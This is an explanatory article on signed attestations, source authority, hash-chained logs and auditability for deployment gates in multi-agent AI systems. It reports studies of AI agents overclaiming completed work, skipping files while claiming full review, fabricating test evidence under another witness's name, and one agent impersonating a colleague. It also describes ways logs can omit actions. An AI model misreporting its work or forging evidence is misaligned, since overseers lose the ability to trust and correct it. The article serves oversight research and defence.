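# Source authority and attestation in multi-agent systems

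## Claims, sources and signatures: the background

Source authority and attestation are two parts of one method for deciding what an automated system may treat as fact. Source authority is a rule, fixed in advance, about which system or institution can establish which kind of fact for a given decision. For example, a licence register may establish that a licence is valid, and a payment ledger that a payment was made. An attestation is a claim signed by an identified party, together with data that tie it to a subject, a purpose and a time. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence, but they matter more now because AI agents have begun to pass work to one another. These agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks in many steps, and one far down the chain often has to act on something it did not see and cannot check.

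### A deployment and its three claims

An agent has finished a software feature, and the next step is to deploy it, replacing the version that customers use. The agent reports that the tests passed, that two people approved the change and that the security scan was clean. The report may well be right, but it is at best a copy of records held in other systems. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) works through this case and sets the following conditions for the deployment.

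| What the agent reports | System that holds the record | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | Continuous-integration (CI) service, which runs the tests on new versions of the code | Tests passed, and they exercise at least 80% of the code |
| Two people approved the change | Code-review system, which stores reviewers' approvals and comments | At least two approvals and no unresolved comments |
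| The security scan was clean | Security scanner | No vulnerabilities rated critical or high |

The *worker* is the agent that did the work. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, such an agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software around the model. The model plans and produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, such as running a command. It then feeds the results back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. The harness usually writes the record of the run as well.

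The three systems in the table are the *sources*. Salfeld-Nebgen calls them "oracles", a term used in blockchain software for services that bring in data from outside the chain. The *gate* (Salfeld-Nebgen's "hub") is a program between the worker and the production servers that checks the sources' statements and permits or refuses the deployment. It applies a *policy*, here the conditions in the right-hand column, which somebody wrote before the request came in. The same facts always give the same decision, and the default is refusal. The worker carries the signed statements from the sources to the gate, but it has none of the signing keys and cannot deploy on its own.

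The harness handles every action the worker takes and can include approval checkpoints, as Reid and colleagues note, which makes it a candidate for the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen objects that controls at this level work with a tool's name, its parameters and the shape of its response, and that a well-formed call to deploy looks the same whether or not anybody reviewed the change. This objection is convincing for the approvals but less so for the tests, since the worker may have run them through the same harness, which would then hold some evidence. Even then, it is doubtful whether software on the worker's side should vouch for the worker.

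### Keys, signatures, hashes and hash chains

For the worker to act as a courier, the gate must be able to check a statement without relying on whoever delivered it. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a *private key* that it keeps secret and a *public key* that anyone may have, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A signing algorithm combines the private key with a message to produce a *digital signature*, which is a string of bits. A verifying algorithm then needs only the public key:

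Sign(private key, message) → signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) approves algorithms designed so that an adversary without the private key cannot produce a valid signature on a different message. Suppose the CI service signs a statement that the tests exercise 74.2% of the code, which is below the threshold. If the worker changes the figure to 94.2%, verification fails, and the worker cannot create a valid replacement signature without the CI service's private key.

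According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a verified signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signed statement to a third party as evidence of where it came from. An auditor can therefore repeat the check months later, which is impossible with an unsigned sentence in a worker's report.

These assurances depend on two conditions that the mathematics cannot guarantee. First, the private key must stay secret, since anyone with a copy can sign as its owner. Second, the verifier must know whose public key it is using. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The signature will verify against the key that came with it. Something must therefore tie the key to an identity. Often this is a certificate,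 a statement signed by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a particular owner. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the gate keeps a list of the sources' public keys, registered beforehand, and rejects a signature from any source not on it.

The sources in the example sign with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. NIST does not expect such schemes to withstand a large quantum computer and will deprecate them by 2030, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. One replacement is ML-DSA, which the US government approved as a standard in August 2024. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had found a weakness in ML-DSA too, but the new method works only on keys much larger than anyone uses. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports no practical consequences for present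 systems. A stolen key is a more immediate risk for anyone building a gate today.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Even a small change in the input changes the digest. For example, the digest of the text "1" begins with 6b86b273, and the digest of "2" begins with d4735e3a. Nobody can feasibly construct an input that gives a chosen digest, or find two different inputs with the same digest; for SHA-256, finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts on average. Matching digests are therefore very good evidence that two files are identical. A CI service can include the digest of the build it tested in its signed statement, and the gate can compare that with the digest of the build about to go live. But anybody who has a file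 can compute its digest, so the digest alone is no evidence of where the file came from.

A *hash chain* extends this protection to a log. Each entry goes into the hash function together with the digest of the entry before it:

digest(n) = Hash(entry n, digest(n − 1))

Altering entry 5 changes its digest, which changes the digest of entry 6, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest digest from before the change will find that it no longer matches. Without such a copy, the change can go undetected, because a writer with sole control of the log can alter entry 5, recompute the digests from there on and present an unbroken chain. The chain also offers no protection against entries that were false when they were written.

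### Who said it, whether that party may establish it, and whether it is true

The gate now receives a validly signed statement that the scan found no critical vulnerabilities. Before this can count as a fact in the decision, somebody must have settled who said it, whether that party is authorized to establish it, and whether it is true. The signature settles only the first question, but the word "verified" tends to blur all three.

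*Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a 1991 paper by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, made "Who said s?" a formal question of its own. Their logic distinguishes a statement from a quotation. The CI service makes a statement when it reports that the tests passed. If the worker then says that the CI service reported a pass, that is a quotation, and only the worker has said anything. A party that quotes another "could be mistaken or lying". Most claims in a chain of agents arrive as quotations, sometimes as quotations of quotations.

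A signature removes the need to rely on the quoting party. Lampson and colleagues observe that one can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be just as confident that the signer sent it. They add that if an untrusted part of such a system fails, the system can wrongly refuse access but will not wrongly grant it. In the deployment, a worker therefore gets a refusal whether it loses the scanner's statement or invents one.

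A valid signature does not show that the signer has the authority to establish the fact. Suppose the code-review system signs the statement about vulnerabilities. The gate can verify where the statement came from, but it should still reject it because the code-review system never scanned anything. The cryptography cannot reveal this, so someone must set a rule of source authority in advance, specifying that vulnerability counts come from the scanner.

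A claim can be wrong even when the proper authority has validly signed it. A scanner may sign a clean result because its list of known vulnerabilities is a year old, and a CI service may sign a pass because a configuration error skipped half of the tests. Either claim would mislead anyone who relied on it. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that although the hub verifies that a source signed the attestation, the truth of the attested fact remains an assumption about that source. Blockchain engineers call this limit the oracle problem. A ledger can preserve a sensor's reading indefinitely but cannot show whether the sensor was broken.

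### Prescriptions and the separation of duties

Salfeld-Nebgen takes the model from institutions that deal with powerful people, such as physicians, judges and financial officers. These institutions mostly leave the person's deliberation alone and require independent evidence when the person takes a consequential action. The main example is a prescription for a controlled drug, which Salfeld-Nebgen says needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), each from a separate authority.

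The US federal rules support the general idea, although they emphasize the prescriber's standing and signature. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Persons entitled to issue prescriptions*, a prescriber needs authorization from the jurisdiction that licensed them and, unless exempt, a federal registration, so two authorities have to agree that this person may prescribe. The rules in the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (the eCFR is a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations) also set out how permission to sign is granted. In an individual practice, one designated person enters the permission and another, who must hold a DEA registration, confirms it with their own credential. At least one of the designated people must verify that the prescriber's registration and state authorizations are current. An assistant may fill in the prescription, much as the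 worker assembles its request to deploy, but only the prescriber may sign it. Any change to the required information after signing cancels the prescription.

A prescription can pass all of this and still be improper. Under the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, it must serve a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist who fills it bears a "corresponding responsibility" alongside the prescriber. An order outside the usual course of professional treatment (or authorized research) does not count as a prescription, whoever signed it. The analogy with a software gate is weaker here, because a pharmacist can refuse a prescription that is formally correct but seems odd, and faces legal penalties for knowingly filling an improper one. The gate only checks the conditions in its policy, without that discretion or liability.

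In computing, the idea goes back to a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, who compared military with commercial security policy. Military policy was mainly about keeping secrets, but businesses also had to guard against authorized staff entering false data, by mistake or for gain. A workshop met that October to respond to the paper, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* sums up their proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Well-formed transactions let people change data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent. Separation of duties, long familiar to accountants, divides an operation among different people, so that the clerk who orders goods does not also confirm that they arrived and approve the payment.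 A dishonest clerk then cannot complete a fraud without an accomplice.

Salfeld-Nebgen cites Clark and Wilson for the requirement that no single party's attestation should suffice. In the deployment, the worker writes the code, the sources establish the facts about it, and the gate decides whether to accept it. This division works only if access rights enforce it. A worker that can edit the CI service's configuration or log in with a reviewer's account can obtain a genuine signature on a claim it wrote itself, and the gate will not detect the problem.

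## How reliable are agents' reports of their own work?

Few deployments would need a gate with separate sources and keys if agents' reports were nearly always right. Several 2026 studies compared these reports with other evidence, such as the tool calls that the harness logged or the final state of a database. Harness logs have problems too, but they aren't the agent's own summary. From under 1% to about 70% of the claims of success were false, depending on the task, the model and the counting method.

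### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a review of 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. All the jobs were feasible, since the files fitted into every model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

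A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the tool output of the agent or one of its subagents. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only about one in five. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

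The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but readers of their reports know that someone still has to check the rest.

The researchers designed the jobs mainly through trial runs with Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler jobs did not reliably elicit the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work. Agents' reports after skipping something are more relevant to a gate, and every model did badly on these.

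In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to use subagents or to work alone, with 600 runs in each condition. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The number of misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, possibly because a coordinating agent knows only what its subagents passed back and so may not notice what they left out.

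### The 3% result

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it has not. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the state of the simulated system with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 conversations from eight model families and sorted the 1,730 that failed by their closing message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as admissions of failure.

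In the airline and retail settings, the agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures (44–52% in Advani's introduction, 45–48% in its detailed results). In telecom, they did so in 3%, or 15 of 442 failures. The most obvious difference is that the simulated telecom customer can also change the system and check whether a fix worked, whereas only the agent can change it in the other two settings. This independent check seems to have nearly eliminated false claims, which would be a strong argument for gates.

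Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one setting of this kind, and it differs from the others in several more ways:

- Telecom tasks are mostly about troubleshooting a device. A customer whose phone still has no signal will mention it, so the agent learns of the failure before it writes its closing message. A gate that checks the work afterwards gives no such warning.
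- The phrases that mark a claim of success come largely from refunds, orders and reservations. An agent that wrongly announced that mobile data was working again could easily use none of them.
- Handing the customer over to a human counts as an admission of failure, and failed support calls may simply end that way more often.
- The agents failed only 11% of the telecom tasks, against 22% in the other two settings, so the failures may be of a different kind.

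The wording problem cannot explain the whole gap. Advani classed 18% of the telecom failures as ambiguous, and even if all of these were false claims, the rate would be about 21%, less than half the rate in the other settings. A human checked 200 clearly labelled failures across the three settings and agreed with the label in 91.5% of them. The difference is probably real, but nobody has yet shown that independent verification causes it.

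Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field and automated tests check what it did, so the result does not depend on how the agent words its report. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in this field, the agent had recorded success. The figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure. The models were old (GPT-4o was among them), so the rate may well be lower for current ones.

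### How many claims of success are false?

These percentages are shares of failed or incomplete runs, but a gate is not told which runs failed. If it relied on the worker's report, the relevant figure would be the share of all success claims that are false, which also depends on how often the worker succeeds.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that wrote code to control a robot and then judged from camera images and sensor data whether the task was complete. A separate verifier also checked each attempt, but the agents could not see its verdict. Agents using OpenAI's Astra model falsely claimed success on 15.0% of failed attempts, and those using Anthropic's Opus did so on 34.2% in one set-up and 26.8% in another. The table uses the published counts from all three studies to show what share of success claims were false. Where a study did not count true claims, the table counts every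 successful run as one, so the real share of false claims is at least as high as the share shown.

| Setting | Success claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, two agent designs (Advani) | 2,014 | 1,425 | 71% |
| Claims of a full file review (Smyth and colleagues) | up to 775 | 409 | at least 53% |
| Robot tasks, Opus (*CodeActionBench*) | 90 | 24 | 27% |
| Airline and retail service (Advani) | up to 5,139 | 601 | at least 12% |
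| Robot tasks, Astra (*CodeActionBench*) | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Telecom service (Advani) | up to 3,623 | 15 | at least 0.4% |

Five percent is a lot for a system that deploys software several times a day, though it may be acceptable for some other purposes. A worker's record on easy tasks is also weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

### Reports from real development work

Benchmarks have a defined end state, which everyday work often lacks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) took 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, and checked them against the records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was *unfaithful*, meaning that the records contradicted it or did not support it, and 57 reports contained three or more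 unfaithful claims. The 37% is a share of reports, most of which make several claims, so it is not comparable with the table above.

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
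| Misreported observations | 45 | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | The agent reported a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

The sample favours errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ in reports at large. The typical error was not outright invention. In the first example, 225 tests had passed and the agent had pushed its changes before it reported "Done", but it had not pushed them to where the user needed them. A reviewer who checked only for signs of genuine work would have found ample evidence of it.

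Reports also leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions from the same collection and found that a final report referred to about one action in eleven. This is not a fault in itself, since a summary has to omit detail. But the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader cannot take a fuller report as a sign of sounder work.

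A natural reply is to have a second model check the report against the transcript. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false success, none scored above 0.65, apparently because confident closing language swayed them.
- Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their model judge accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human had marked as unsupported, and they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.
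- Yang and colleagues did much better with the newer GPT-6 Astra. Given their list of typical errors, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

Such a judge is useful for review, but it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also works from the worker's transcript, which may not contain the fact in question. For example, the judge can't tell whether a manager approved a change if the approval is stored elsewhere.

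### Test evidence in another source's name

In the cases so far, the agent made its claims in its own name. In Nidus, a system for controlling software development by AI agents, an agent attributed its claims to another source. Nidus keeps requirements, designs and evidence in a single file and checks every change against a set of rules before saving it. Each piece of evidence has a "witness" field for the source that vouches for it. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) reports that an agent entered "governance-audit" as the witness and "passed" as the status for features it had never tested. The paper lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence during development but doesn't give the total number of submissions.

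The rules treated the field as another source's statement, but the worker could write anything in it. Gorinevski added three defences. Nidus now accepts only witnesses on a list of registered names. It also requires a server-computed hash of the test files. A single tool runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the evidence in one operation.

The third defence, having the tool write the evidence itself, probably provides most of the protection, because the agent can request a test but cannot supply the result. With only a list of names, an agent could still enter "ci-pipeline", which is on the list. A hash of the test files identifies the tests but doesn't show that anyone ran them. Where the source and the gate run on different systems, the source's signing key serves the same purpose as having the tool write the evidence.

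Gorinevski notes that the defences assume the core program is uncompromised, the test runners report results accurately, and whoever writes the rules can be trusted. The account comes from the system's developer, and all the deployments were within one organization. The account is good evidence that such fabrication happens, but not of how common it is elsewhere.

### What agents catch when they check their own work

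In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models working through a command line on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. For each run, they found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution and recreated it in a fresh environment. They then ran the official grader and compared the result with the agent's own checks.

The agents checked their solution in 99.53% of cases, although the harness's base prompt did not tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. Checking also raised average accuracy from 32% for the first solution to 57% for the final one.

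A clean result was much weaker evidence. The agents detected only 61.43% of their wrong solutions, and when a check found no error, the solution was correct just 51.52% of the time. This low figure is partly due to the difficulty of the tasks. About 32% of first solutions were correct, 90% of the correct ones passed the agent's check, and so did roughly 39% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule:

P(correct | no error found) = (0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52

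A clean check thus raised the probability of a correct solution from 32% to about 52%. For a worker whose first solutions were right 80% of the time, the same check would raise it to about 90%. A clean check from a better model will therefore be more trustworthy, but mainly because the model makes fewer mistakes. Stronger models were not better at finding their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B detected 72%. The errors that remain in a strong model's work are probably harder to detect.

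### What a self-report is still good for

A self-report can still help the gate find the right record at the source. The worker can report which version it built, which test run covered it and where it pushed the result. If it names the wrong test run, the mistake causes only a delay, because the record will not match the version about to go live. Yang and colleagues recommend that every claim of completion specify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified.

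Admissions of failure deserve more credit than claims of success. In *CodeActionBench*, the agents claimed success on 120 of the 126 attempts that had succeeded, so they wrongly reported failure on six at most. Advani's totals for AppWorld imply that all 454 recorded failures were genuine, although about three quarters of the runs with an entry had failed. A gate can usually act on an admission without a signature, because a mistaken admission only delays the action. The exception is when stopping is itself dangerous, for example when a worker reports that it could not carry out an urgent repair.

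Self-reports can also help people decide what to check first. Advani trained a simple classifier on the text of the tau2-bench conversations. Reviewers who checked the 10% it rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, along with one false alarm for every real case. However, the classifier is easy to fool. After a model rewrote 50 honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, the classifier changed its verdict on only ten. A low suspicion score should therefore not count as evidence that the work is complete.

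### Lies, mistakes and inferences

When a worker wrongly reports that a feature works, it may have lied, been mistaken, or inferred success from an intermediate result.

Lying is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what the agent intended. Even in the Nidus case, which looks clear, the model might have filled in a required field with whatever usually satisfies the form, without planning to deceive. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining an overclaim as a report that the agent's own records contradict. They suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. OpenAI had blamed such rewards for false claims by its o3 model and trained a later model, GPT-5, to admit failure. The still later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

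An agent's mistake can look just like a lie to an observer. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes certified the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. It may have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced the version it knew. Agents also fail to use evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

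In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent drew an inference from an intermediate result. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt, under conditions the test had not covered. The gap between test results and later performance can be very large. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents to order. The agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available to their builder averaged 9.9 on new cases.

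The difference matters to whoever trains the model or decides what access to give it, since a worker that lies may also try to tamper with the sources. The gate can treat all of these workers alike because it relies on the CI service's signed statement, not on what the worker believed. But it can still repeat the third error if its policy accepts a passed test as proof that the feature works under conditions the test never covered.

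## Why signing one's own log is not enough

Securing the log behind a report does not ensure that the report is reliable. The harness already records what the worker does, so it could link the entries in a hash chain and sign them with little extra effort. This would make later changes easier to detect, but it would not protect against entries that were false from the start or show that the harness recorded everything.

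### What a hash chain catches

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this protection on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They tampered with the log in four ways, at ten positions each. They started with a plain hash chain, then added batch digests, which condense every 100 entries into one value, and finally published these digests on a public blockchain, where the log's owner cannot change them. The table shows how much of the tampering each setup detected.

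| Tampering | Hash chain | With batch digests | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its digest. The last row reflects the weakness described earlier, that a log's owner can recompute the whole chain and only a digest held by someone else exposes this. The full system added about 48 microseconds per action, so the delay is not a reason to avoid it.

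Even so, the system protects only the entries that reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. They also warn that nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries), but a log could score 3 even if half of the events were missing.

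In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such logs. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly verified in all 28 runs, since nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

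Entries can also go missing without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it rejects. Dai and colleagues examined 28 unmodified runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread across 19 of the runs, were missing from the saved records. The surviving entries were accurate and in order, and a signature over them would have been valid.

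### One month of external emails

To establish what evidence would be enough, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) starts with the claim being checked. It calls a claim *auditable* if somebody has specified four things before the check: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain.

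For a claim that every action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- *Supported*: independent evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each action met the policy.
- *Contradicted*: authenticated records establish at least one violation. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
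- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing one.

Zhao et al. construct a teaching example in which a firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao et al. replace this with a narrower claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each of these emails must fall within a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, because approving them one at a time might encourage people to approve without checking.

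Three systems keep the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Zhao et al. consider the claim under five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
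| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient, and the grant came before the delivery | This email met the policy |
| C | For another, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
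| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

The claim cannot be decided in State A because a configuration shows what the agent could do, not what it did. State B settles the claim in the firm's favour for one email, because the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery, and the gateway computed the attachment's hash itself. To prove the March claim, the firm would still need a match for every other delivery.

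In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat interface. A person may well have clicked the button and meant it, but the confirmation comes from software on the agent's side, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The narrower claim is therefore false, even if the firm's original sentence was loosely true of this email. That finding doesn't establish what the person intended or who is legally responsible.

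The email in state D also has no grant on file, but here the grant may have existed and been lost with the server's log. Calling the email a violation would treat a missing record as proof that no grant was made. The auditor should report the loss of the log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

A signed log was supposed to prevent State E, in which the agent's log passes every cryptographic check but omits the fourth email. Without the gateway, the auditor would not know that this email existed. The agent may have sent it by a route that it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor could tell if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

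### Two histories with the same log

Zhao et al. prove that these gaps are not a matter of poor engineering. Their model has two kinds of record-keeper:

- The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An *independent writer*, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can neither alter nor forge these records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.

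A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule takes only the records as input. It is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The central lemma concerns two worlds, w₁ and w₂, that leave the same records. The claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The rule receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same verdict:

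records(w₁) = records(w₂) ⇒ verdict(w₁) = verdict(w₂)

Suppose that in world w₁ the agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant. In world w₂ it also sends c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log lists only a and b in both worlds, so nobody can tell from it which world they are in. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule using only the log must return "undecidable" in both.

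The first corollary, on *coverage*, is that the rule can never return "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records that the rule reads. This condition always holds when the rule reads only the agent's own log. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken a forbidden action and left it out of its log. The records would stay the same but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies.

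The same reasoning applies to *authorization*. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, but only the agent's interface recorded the approval. There is a twin world in which the interface wrote the same entry but no person approved anything. The same problem arises if an independent record shows an approval but omits the recipient, since the person might have approved a different recipient. Without an independent record of the approval and its details, no sound rule can return "supported".

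A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries, and it is *complete* if no entry is missing. Signatures, hash chains and a digest of the log that a third party keeps all protect integrity. But if the agent sends an email and never logs it, every check still succeeds, so these checks can't show that the log is complete.

These proofs are short because they depend mostly on one assumption, that the audited party may leave things out. Anyone certain that a harness never drops an entry can reject the conclusion, but SWE-agent shows that even an untampered harness can drop entries. The proofs also assume that the audited party never invents an action, which is less realistic given the fabricated test evidence in Nidus. Removing this assumption only adds possible worlds, so the three corollaries still hold.

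The results also show that a longer key, a better hash function or a more intelligent auditor cannot distinguish two worlds that leave the same records. Taking the recording out of the audited party's control can help. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that passes on tool calls in protected hardware, which could prove to outsiders that the software is an unmodified, published version. They have not built this, and an agent might still find a way to bypass it.

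*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) also uses a three-way verdict, with "undetermined" for runs whose records are not enough to tell compliance from violation. According to Zhao et al., the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, and the first of these duties will apply from December 2027. But the Act does not specify which records are enough to settle a given claim.

### Why refuting a claim is easier

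One violation is enough to refute a claim about every email. Zhao et al. prove that if the records show an email that the policy covers, and a complete grant log has no matching grant, then "contradicted" is correct in every world consistent with those records, however many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. Independent records alone are not sufficient, because a gateway that the agent can bypass would not reveal every violation.

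The refutation assumes that the audited party doesn't invent actions. In state C, the gateway shows the delivery, but the agent's own log identifies the agent as the sender. Accepting that entry is reasonable because it counts against the party that wrote it. An auditor who suspected that the log attributed a person's email to the agent would also want the gateway to identify the sender.

The deployment gate described earlier has two conditions that a worker's log could not establish, and the same asymmetry applies to them. "The tests passed for this build" concerns a single event, so one accurate record from the CI service can establish it. "No unresolved comments" is a claim that something does not exist, so the code-review system can establish it only if its list of comments is complete.

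### What readers can tell from a harness's record

With most existing harnesses, an auditor has to trust the harness's own account of what happened. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, in one case with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable. Language models made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A second model, from another vendor, also found no framework that met the standard.

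To test whether a careful reader could still find the problems from the record alone, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the worker's model. Three language models then read the records, along with two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models had to identify the original fault, quote their evidence, and say which quotations were *corroborated*, meaning that they rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule checked these labels.

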